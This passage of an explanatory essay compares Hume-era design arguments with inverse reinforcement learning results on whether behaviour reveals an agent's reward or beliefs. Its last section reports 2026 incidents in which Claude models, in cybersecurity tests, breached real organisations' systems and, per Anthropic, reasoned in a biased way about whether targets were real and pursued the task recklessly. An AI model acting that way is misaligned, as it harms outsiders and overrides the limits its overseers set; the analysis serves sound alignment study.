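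His scientific examples are harder to dismiss. A law of gravity with an exponent of 2 fits the measurements, and so does one whose exponent differs from 2 only after many decimal places. "All emeralds are green" fits every emerald seen so far, and so does "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before 2050 and blue afterwards. No present observation distinguishes the two hypotheses in either pair, yet everyone prefers the simpler one. Without some such preference, we could hardly predict anything.

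We do need some preference for simple hypotheses, but it doesn't follow that the preference applies to the number of gods. Physicists can test hypotheses about the exponent by measuring it more precisely, and people can test hypotheses about the colour of emeralds in 2050 by looking at one then. But if a committee of gods agreed about everything, no future observation of their work would show that there were several of them.

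We would also need to agree on how to measure simplicity. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, argues that Swinburne has no workable way to count the properties that a hypothesis postulates. "Bachelor" could stand for two properties, being unmarried and being a man, or for four, being unmarried, adult, male and human. The obvious rule is to count a property only if the hypothesis implies that something has it. By that rule, "if there are black holes, they all emit Hawking radiation" postulates no properties, because it doesn't imply that there are any black holes.

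Swinburne must therefore let hypotheses postulate properties that they only mention. If he adds that a hypothesis postulates whatever its logical consequences postulate, then "snow is white" absurdly postulates being a proton, because it implies "either snow is white or there are protons". Without this addition, he loses his reason for saying that "this tablet contains aspirin" postulates containing an acid. The problem weakens the claim that one god with unlimited powers is simpler overall, but it doesn't directly weaken the preference for one god, because gods are easier to count than properties. Langtry draws no conclusion about whether theism is simple.

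Swinburne says in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse* (2012) that without an objective notion of simplicity, there is no objective fact about which hypotheses the evidence makes probable. He thinks the practice of scientists, historians and detectives supplies that notion. Ostrowick (2017), in a thesis on arguments for theism, concludes that even simplicity can't determine the prior probabilities Swinburne needs.

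### Sober's likelihood argument

The American philosopher of science Elliott Sober sets the priors aside and looks only at the likelihoods. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002), he warns that a hypothesis isn't improbable just because it makes what we saw improbable. Any particular sequence of fifty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion, but seeing such a sequence is no reason to think the coin unfair. Evidence of this kind can only favour one hypothesis over another. To establish that the eye is evidence of design, we have to show that it is more probable if a designer made it than if another specified process did.

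Sober argues that we can't do this, because "a designer made it" gives the eye no definite probability. A designer who wanted animals to see, and knew how to arrange it, would probably have produced eyes. One who cared only about rocks would not. If $E$ is the existence of eyes, $D$ is the hypothesis of a designer, and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are the different aims and abilities the designer might have, then

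$$P(E\mid D)=\sum_i P(E\mid D,A_i)\,P(A_i\mid D).$$

Suppose that a designer who wanted animals to see would produce eyes with probability 0.9, and that any other designer never would. If the probability that the designer wants animals to see is 0.5, $P(E\mid D)$ is 0.45. If that probability is 0.01, $P(E\mid D)$ is 0.009. If a rival process would produce eyes with probability 0.1, eyes would favour design in the first case and count against it in the second. The 0.6 in the committee example also depends on assumptions like these.

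We could rescue the design hypothesis by assuming that the designer wanted exactly what we see, but a similar assumption could rescue any hypothesis. Casurella's alien, for example, succeeds because of an assumption about sneezes made up for the purpose. Sober therefore requires assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities to have support independent of the order we are trying to explain. We have plenty of such support for watchmakers, because we know what people want and can make.

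Sober's argument goes further than the objection Hume has Epicurus make. Epicurus granted that there was a designer and denied that we could learn much about him. If Sober is right, we need to know something about the designer before the order can be evidence that he exists, and Paley can't get that knowledge from the same order.

### Replies to Sober

Boudry and Leuridan (2011), in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, reject the design argument but also reject Sober's restriction, because they think it would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly sound. One possible example is that archaeologists who dig up an oddly shaped tool may be sure that someone made it long before they know what it was for. Sober could answer that archaeologists know plenty about toolmakers in general. That answer is less convincing for a signal from an unknown civilisation in space, although even there we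 would assume that the senders shared some of our interests, such as getting noticed.

Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify what we know. Sober's rule makes this hard to argue, because if we have no idea what a designer would want, neither a badly designed organ nor suffering is evidence against one. Sober accepts this consequence, but Boudry and Leuridan consider it a mistake.

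Defenders of design can also include the designer's aims in the hypothesis from the start. *Between the Designer and God* argues for a fully theistic version of the design argument over a minimal one about some unspecified designer. An orderly world is fairly probable if a good God wanted living creatures, which answers the complaint that the design hypothesis predicts nothing definite. But adding these aims lowers the prior, because "there is a good designer who wanted living creatures" can't be more probable than "there is a designer". Swinburne accepts that claiming more makes a hypothesis more likely to be false, but thinks simplicity matters more. His answer to Sober therefore depends on the disputed preference for simplicity.

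### Three ways out

In the example with one designer and a committee, the odds stayed at 3 to 1. The debate offers three ways to justify or change such odds.

- **Independent knowledge of the kind of cause.** If we had watched a hundred worlds come into being, and single designers had made seventy-five of them, odds of 3 to 1 would be a finding. Hume's footprint and Paley's watch both work because we know people from elsewhere. Hume's complaint is that we have no such record for makers of worlds.
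- **A justified prior.** We may have reasons for starting at 3 to 1 that don't come from a record of similar cases. Swinburne's appeal to simplicity is an attempt to provide them. It has to persuade someone who starts at 1 to 3, since the observed order won't.
- **New evidence on which the hypotheses disagree.** Swinburne's argument from workmanship has the right form. Suppose a single designer would give any new region of space the familiar law of gravity with probability 0.6, and a quarrelsome committee would do so with probability 0.3. One such region moves the odds from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, and ten independent ones move them to 3,072 to 1. A critic can restore the tie by supposing that the committee never quarrels, but that is a narrower hypothesis than "a committee", and it gets only part of the committee's prior probability.

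## Does a complete record of behaviour determine a reward function?

Different reward functions can explain an agent's behaviour equally well, just as one god and several gods working together explained the world's order equally well. For reward functions, mathematicians can list all the alternatives that fit the behaviour.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy, what each action leads to, and that the agent acts to maximise some reward. This is much better evidence than anyone has about a real model, but it doesn't tell the observer what the reward is if the agent acts in only one environment. With a second environment, the observer can work out the reward only under assumptions that are hard to check for a trained network.

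### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and building agents that behave successfully in a particular domain. An engineer could copy a good driver's actions, but a reward function is often a much shorter description, and it may still apply on roads the driver never took.

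An environment here consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now.

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. In the version that Amin and Singh give in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), $R$ lists the reward for each state, and a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

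$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of going from each state to each other state under the policy, $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that takes action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state by following its policy. So the condition is that the agent could never do better by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy.

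If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. It also holds for any other constant reward, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever happens has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything it does is optimal. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is therefore consistent with a reward that doesn't depend on coins, walls or directions. Amin and Singh add that further experiments can't rule out such a reward, because an indifferent agent might do anything, including what an agent with a real preference would do.

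*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another rival reward function that always fits. It rewards the agent for doing whatever it does in each state, and gives nothing for any other action. This is no more informative than Casurella's alien whose sneezes always produce an orderly universe.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell proposed rules for choosing among them, such as taking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Engineers need some such rule to get an answer. But like Swinburne's appeal to simplicity, the rule is a way of choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and the agent's behaviour doesn't support that choice.

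### When the agent's choices are partly random

A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals very little about its reward, because we see which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues therefore studied an agent whose choices are random in a known way, because it gets a bonus for varying them as well as its reward. It takes every action sometimes but better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. If the reward were constant, the agent would take every action equally often, so an observer who sees it favour one can rule out a constant reward.

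Let $v(s)$ be the total that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting discounted rewards and bonuses. The probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-v(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]+v(s).$$

The symbols mean the following:

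- $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which the observer wants to find.
- $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of that action in that state, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on the bonus. When it is close to 0 the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is large the agent chooses almost evenly.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ is the average of $v$ over the states that the action might lead to.
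- $v$ is the value function just described.

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $v$, and Cao and colleagues proved that the policy does not constrain $v$. If we assign any number to each state and use those numbers as $v$ in the formula, we get a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. The numbers are also the agent's true value function under that reward. Every reward that fits the policy comes from some choice of $v$.

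With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free variables, one for each state. With ten states and five actions, for example, the reward function has fifty numbers and the policy supplies forty, so ten variables remain free.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why behaviour leaves out some information about the reward function. The agent's choice in a state depends only on how the actions compare with one another, so adding the same amount to every action's total value in that state doesn't change what the agent does.

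### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two buttons. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. In A the agent presses "stay" with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.5.

One observer sets $v$ to 0 in both states. Another sets $v(A)=4$ and $v(B)=0$. The formula then gives them these rewards:

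| State and button | Probability | Reward if $v(A)=v(B)=0$ | Reward if $v(A)=4$, $v(B)=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| A, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| B, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B, move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.69 |

The second observer's reward for moving out of A, for instance, is $\log 0.2-0.5\times 0+4=2.39$.

The observers disagree about which button gives more immediate reward in A. The first observer thinks staying does. The second thinks moving does, but that the agent usually stays because being in A next is valuable. On the second account, staying has a total value of $1.78+0.5\times 4=3.78$ and moving has a total value of 2.39. The gap is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, so the agent stays four times as often as it moves. The first observer's rewards have the same gap, so both accounts predict that the agent will stay 80% of the time, however long anyone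 watches.

Now suppose the agent stops caring about the future, so that $\gamma$ is 0 and it chooses by the immediate reward alone. The first observer predicts that it will still stay in A 80% of the time, and the second predicts 35%, even though their accounts agreed perfectly about the old behaviour.

### Reward shaping

The second reward adds 4 to the first for any action the agent takes in A, and subtracts 2 for any action that leads to A. An agent about to enter A loses 2 now and gains 4 at the next step, which is worth 2 now because the discount factor is 0.5. These changes cancel out, so the agent should act the same way under both rewards.

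Engineers deliberately make such additions to the reward to help an agent learn a task in which rewards are rare, a method called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged for ordinary optimisers. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues extended this result to agents that randomise their choices. Using the theorem of Cao and colleagues, they also showed that shaping is the only change to the reward that doesn't affect such an agent's policy.

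Economists had the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are.

The ambiguity gets worse if the agent never reaches some situations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the observer can then also change the rewards in those situations in any way, as long as the agent would still never reach them. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, the agent never encountered a coin anywhere but the far right.

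Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If the penalty for entering A depends on the agent actually arriving there, it still cancels out in any new environment, and both rewards predict the same behaviour as long as the agent's discount factor stays the same. But if the reward depends only on the state and the button, as $f$ does, the cancellation relies on what the buttons did in the original environment. If someone rewires them so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place, the first reward predicts that an agent in A will press "stay" 80% of the time, and the second predicts 10%.

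### Adding a second record

The two accounts disagree once the discount factor or the environment changes, so an observer who sees the agent's behaviour before and after the change can choose between them. In the two-state example, if $d$ is $v(A)-v(B)$ when $\gamma$ is 0.5, then by the formula the reward for staying in A exceeds the reward for moving by $1.39-0.5d$. When $\gamma$ is 0, this gap is the logarithm of the odds of staying. If the agent now stays in A 35.1% of the time, the odds are 0.351 to 0.649 and the gap is −0.61, so $d=4$, as in the second observer's account. The observer can check this result against the agent's behaviour in B, where $d=4$ implies that the agent will stay 88% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.

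This recovers the reward function except for a constant, which could be added to every reward without affecting the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues proved that the method works in general for two agents with the same reward but sufficiently different discount factors or environments. They also tested it on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Using only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program found the true reward from all six random starting points, up to a constant and small numerical errors.

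*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether the two cases differ enough. With $n$ states, the observer has $2n$ unknown values, one for each state in each case. Each action in each state gives an equation connecting these values, because both policies must imply the same reward. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when $2n-1$ of these equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. If only the discount factor changes, the result depends on whether the actions differ enough in the states they lead to.

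The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states, and all of them met it. So did a 100-square grid in which the agent's moves went astray more often in one environment than in the other. But the choice of environment matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. Demonstrations in the first grid are enough to recover a reward that works in both, but those in the second are not.

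Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to determine the reward function if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Suppose an agent gets ten extra points on every sunny day. It can't make the sun shine, so the extra points never affect its decisions, and nobody could discover them by watching it.

We may still be able to predict what such an agent will do. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent on a windy grid and tried to infer its reward from its behaviour under different wind patterns. They gained no further information after four patterns, and still couldn't identify the reward. Yet an agent trained on the reward they had inferred behaved correctly under a new wind pattern. They proved that predictions carry over to a new environment if and only if watching the agent there would teach us nothing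 more about its reward. So the hidden preference for sunshine is harmless until someone gives the agent control of the weather, when knowing about the preference would matter most.

An observer can also need fewer records if they assume something about the form of the reward. If it depends only on the state, for instance, a single policy can be enough. The observer can partly check this assumption. No such reward could produce the behaviour in the two-state example, because an agent that valued A for its own sake would also tend to move there from B, and this one moves only half the time. Rolland and colleagues give another example, a model of a firm whose productivity is beyond its control. They couldn't identify the firm's reward from behaviour alone. They then used prior knowledge of what a firm might care about to assume that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and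 investment, and with that assumption they could recover the weights exactly.

### Environments chosen by the investigator

Amin and Singh went further and let the investigator design the environments. They considered ordinary optimisers that don't randomise their choices, and rewards that depend only on the state.

They first rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1, which removes the harmless ambiguity about units. They also set aside the agent with a constant reward. A better experiment could remove the ambiguity that remains.

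In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the trip. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations, but an observer can distinguish them by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

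An investigator with complete control over the environment can measure every reward. They first pair the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The investigator finds the worst state in the same way. They then offer the agent, in each remaining state, a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of ending in the best state, the reward for its present state is 0.3, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each of these experiments halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. With 100 states, about 21 experiments would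 find every reward to within 0.01.

Nobody has that much control over a real agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh also tested a more limited investigator, who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best standard method they tried was still off by more than 5 points on at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the right one.

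### One reward and a known kind of rationality

All these results assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every record. They also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, including how far ahead it looks and how random its choices are.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, examined what happens if the observer is wrong about the discount factors. Sometimes no reward fits the records, which shows that something is wrong. In other cases exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, but it is false. In the two-state example, suppose the observer thinks the agent's original discount factor was 0.25, when it was 0.5. The equation becomes $1.39-0.25d=-0.61$, so $d=8$. The resulting reward fits both records perfectly, but it makes the reward for staying in A 6.47 higher than for staying in B, when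 the true difference is 2.47.

Yao and colleagues found the same thing in a small simulated task. With records from two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried gave a unique reward that fitted the records, and about 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks. With three agents, only the correct discount factors gave a reward that fitted, in this task and in two others. An observer with records from more agents can therefore detect a mistake about the discount factors, if the agents are otherwise rational in the way the observer assumes. The problem is harder for an observer who doesn't know what kind of rationality to expect.

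The theorems require the agent to work out the best policy for each new environment, which a trained network with fixed parameters may not do. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one agent could supply all the records if it adapted as its environment changed. But if someone secretly rewired the two buttons, a network that couldn't detect the change would go on pressing "stay" in A 80% of the time. An observer who assumed that it had adapted would take this as support for the first reward, even if the second was correct. Developers could retrain the network in the new environment, but then they would have to show that the retrained network had kept the same objective.

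Hume's observer is in the first situation that Cao and colleagues describe, where he sees one agent in one world and can vary neither. Their theorem supports his view that the work leaves a great deal open about its maker, even if we grant that there is a single maker who acts rationally in a known way, which is more than Epicurus conceded. An investigator who can build mazes can vary the world, and so has the kind of experience that Philo asked Cleanthes for.

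But Hume also called it arbitrary to suppose that a cause known only from its effects will keep acting with the same energy in another place or time. The observer supposes something similar by assuming that a single reward explains both records. If no reward fits both, the observer knows that at least one assumption is false, but a reward can fit even when an assumption is false, as it did for the observer who had the wrong discount factor.

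## Can a model's aims be separated from its beliefs and its mistakes?

A chess player who loses her queen may have blundered, sacrificed it as part of a plan, or decided to let her young nephew win. We can't infer what she wanted from the move unless we know how well she plays and what she thought would happen next. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

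Hume's characters face the same difficulty with the maker of the world. In Part X of the *Dialogues*, Philo repeats Epicurus's old questions about whether God is unable or unwilling to prevent evil. The world's misery is consistent with both a kind maker who is too weak to prevent it and a powerful one who doesn't want to.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this problem mathematically. It examines whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often act irrationally.

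They describe an agent by a pair, $(p,R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's habits of reasoning, good and bad. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

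Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function it receives. A machine that tries to help could therefore do badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its regret, the reward it loses by not acting optimally, at least half the maximum possible.

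They pick out three simple pairs, which they call degenerate. The table applies them to the CoinRun agent, which ran to the right and ignored the coin.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing. It just runs right. |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and always succeeds. |
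| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does in each situation, 0 for anything else | The agent dislikes every move it makes, and always picks the worst one. |

We can also reverse a sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R).$$

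An agent that wants to go right and usually succeeds behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid going right and fails just as often.

Someone who knew the agent's whole policy could predict what it would do without considering these differences, but the differences matter when someone changes the agent. Suppose further training improved a chess program's planner but left its reward alone. A program with a reward for winning would win more often, while one with a reward for losing, which had been winning because of planning mistakes, would start to lose.

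### Why more environments and simpler explanations don't help

Observing the agent in a second environment can rule out some reward functions if the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, the observer can attribute any unexpected behaviour to the planner. If the agent turns left in a new maze, it may want something on the left, or it may make mistakes in mazes like that one. No environment can distinguish a planner and reward function from the same pair with both negated, because the two minus signs always cancel.

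An observer might hope to reject the stranger pairs by preferring simple explanations, as Swinburne does with gods. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the policy by giving the reward to the planner. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
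2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does". So the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The pair we would recognise as right for a human being is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify the size of every mistake. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would separate what each person really wanted to pay from the effect of the digits, and explain why that effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because in them either none or all of the agent's behaviour counts as a mistake.

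Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Choosing the simplest reward function gives one that is zero everywhere, and choosing the simplest planner gives the greedy one. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of situations and greedy in the rest.

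### What the result depends on

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair needs a very long program. They therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code, and they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Langtry found a similar gap in Swinburne's argument, which needs an agreed way to count properties. An observer can do little with the gap in Armstrong and Mindermann's claim, though, because they would have to know which pair was right before they could design a language that favours it.

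The claim that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and it may be false for some machines. We can describe a chess program that looks ahead and picks the move most likely to win in far less space than a list of its moves. But the degenerate pairs can use the same short program to generate the moves, so the sensible description is at best as simple as they are. The reverse description, in which the program aims to lose and picks the moves that serve that aim worst, is also just as simple.

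Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let a machine make the same judgements.

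They also compare their theorem with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. That claim concerns the step from facts to values, whereas Epicurus's objection to the design argument concerns the step from observed facts to unobserved ones. The comparison suits a machine that has to decide what it should do for someone better than it suits a trained model, because what a trained model is trying to bring about, if anything, is a fact about the model. The extra assumptions we need could then be discoveries about how such models work, like our knowledge that people who leave footprints usually have two feet.

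### Does it help to know how a model was built?

Developers know things about a model that no psychologist knows about a person, including its training data, its training reward and the value of every parameter. They can also run many copies from the same starting point and change what each one sees. This gives them good evidence about the model's skill. If a model reliably solves one kind of problem, a failure on a problem of that kind is less likely to come from lack of ability.

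However, the training reward can't separate one compatible pair of planner and objective from another. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters according to what the model does, and all the compatible pairs produce the same behaviour. Knowing how the model was trained would help if we could use it to work out which planners and objectives networks tend to form.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar hope about people. Some human biases may be efficient ways of using a limited brain in our ancestors' environment, in which case we might work out the human planner from our evolutionary history. But we would have to assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false. The equivalent assumption about a model is that it pursues its training reward as well as it can. Anyone who assumed this about the CoinRun agent would have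 concluded that it wanted coins but was bad at getting them.

Looking inside the agent may help when its behaviour fits opposite aims. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that he can win only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the winning pair. She acts rationally in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites.

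If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards, Bob and the chance of winning. The paper's imaginary version of the procedure labels these parts in plain English, but a trained network's parameters have no labels.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

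In the poker game, an observer who knew what Alice believed about Bob's cards could tell what she wanted. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that we know what an AI wants but not its model of the world. They also assume that the AI always does what it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment. They then ask which actions we can rule out once the environment changes.

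Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure, and A works for half of them and B for all of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

The original data don't show how A or B would work on the other three-fifths of patients once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The AI may therefore expect A to work for 20% to 80% of all patients, and B for 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the world that fit the original data perfectly. In one, A would work for 20% of patients at the new clinic and B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. We can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though we know its objective and have complete data on both treatments.

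Sometimes we can. Let $P_A(S,H)$ be the probability, in the original environment, that a patient given A has healthy blood pressure and that the treatment succeeds. Let $P_A(H)$ be the probability that such a patient has healthy blood pressure. In this two-treatment case, we can be sure that the AI won't choose A if and only if

$$P_B(S,H)>P_A(S,H)+1-P_A(H).$$

The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from B in the new clinic, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so we can't rule out A. But suppose nine in ten of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, $P_B(S,H)$ was 0.8, and $P_A(S,H)$ was 0.2. Then 0.8 exceeds 0.2 + 0.1, and we can rule out A. We can therefore infer more from the original behaviour when the new conditions were already common.

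Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several environments can narrow the range further. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

They also consider the case where we are unsure of the AI's objective. Suppose the AI has its own measure of a successful treatment, which agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes. When its objective was known, the AI could have thought B was anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. Now the range runs from 64 points worse to 82 points better. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, it runs from 100 points worse to 100 points better.

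### An experiment with known motives

An observer may do better if there are only a few possible motives and the observer knows what they are. To test this, Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, told a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play a text-based dungeon game as one of 36 characters. They assigned each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They call these outlooks belief systems, but the outlooks are values, not beliefs about facts.

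The researchers kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in keeping with its profile. After further filtering, they had 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps. They trained other neural networks on most of these games, labelled with the correct characters, and tested whether the networks could identify the characters in the rest.

The networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the moral outlook 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule also calculated that the networks recovered 97% of the available information about motivations and 16.3% of the available information about moral outlooks. They report this as a 6.1-fold gap, though the rounded percentages give about 6.0.

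Moral outlooks may be harder to identify because characters can do the same thing for different reasons. A character who helps a stranger may be acting out of kindness, following a rule or hoping for a favour later. Cruelty has fewer explanations, and the networks did better on evil characters (43.0% on average) than on good ones (30.5%). Some errors may also come from the role-playing. One "chaotic evil" character, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the profile.

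The result for motivations doesn't show that we can read a trained model's objective from its behaviour. The networks had thousands of labelled examples and only four answers to choose from, and the researchers had put objects in the dungeon to appeal to different motivations. When Starace and Soule gave the same networks games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for moral outlooks. The networks had learned how Llama 3.1-8B plays a character who wants wealth or safety, and much of this didn't carry over to other models playing the same characters.

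### Did the Claude models know their targets were real?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

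If a model believed that its target was part of the exercise, then it was doing what the testers had asked. If it suspected otherwise, it was willing to risk harming outsiders in order to finish a task. To see how belief and aim can trade off, suppose that finishing is worth $G$ to the model, that harming a real system would cost it $H$, and that it thinks the target is real with probability $q$. It will go ahead if

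$$G>qH.$$

If $q$ is 0.01, the model will go ahead even if it minds harming a real system ($H$) 99 times as much as it values finishing ($G$). If $q$ is 0.9, it will go ahead only if $H$ is less than about 1.1 times $G$. So a careful model with a false belief about whether the system is real can carry out the same attack as a careless model with a true one.

In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that the models held a false belief, because their written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now found that Claude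 had reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

Anthropic reached this view partly by editing the incident records and letting the models continue from the edited versions. The results differ a good deal between models.

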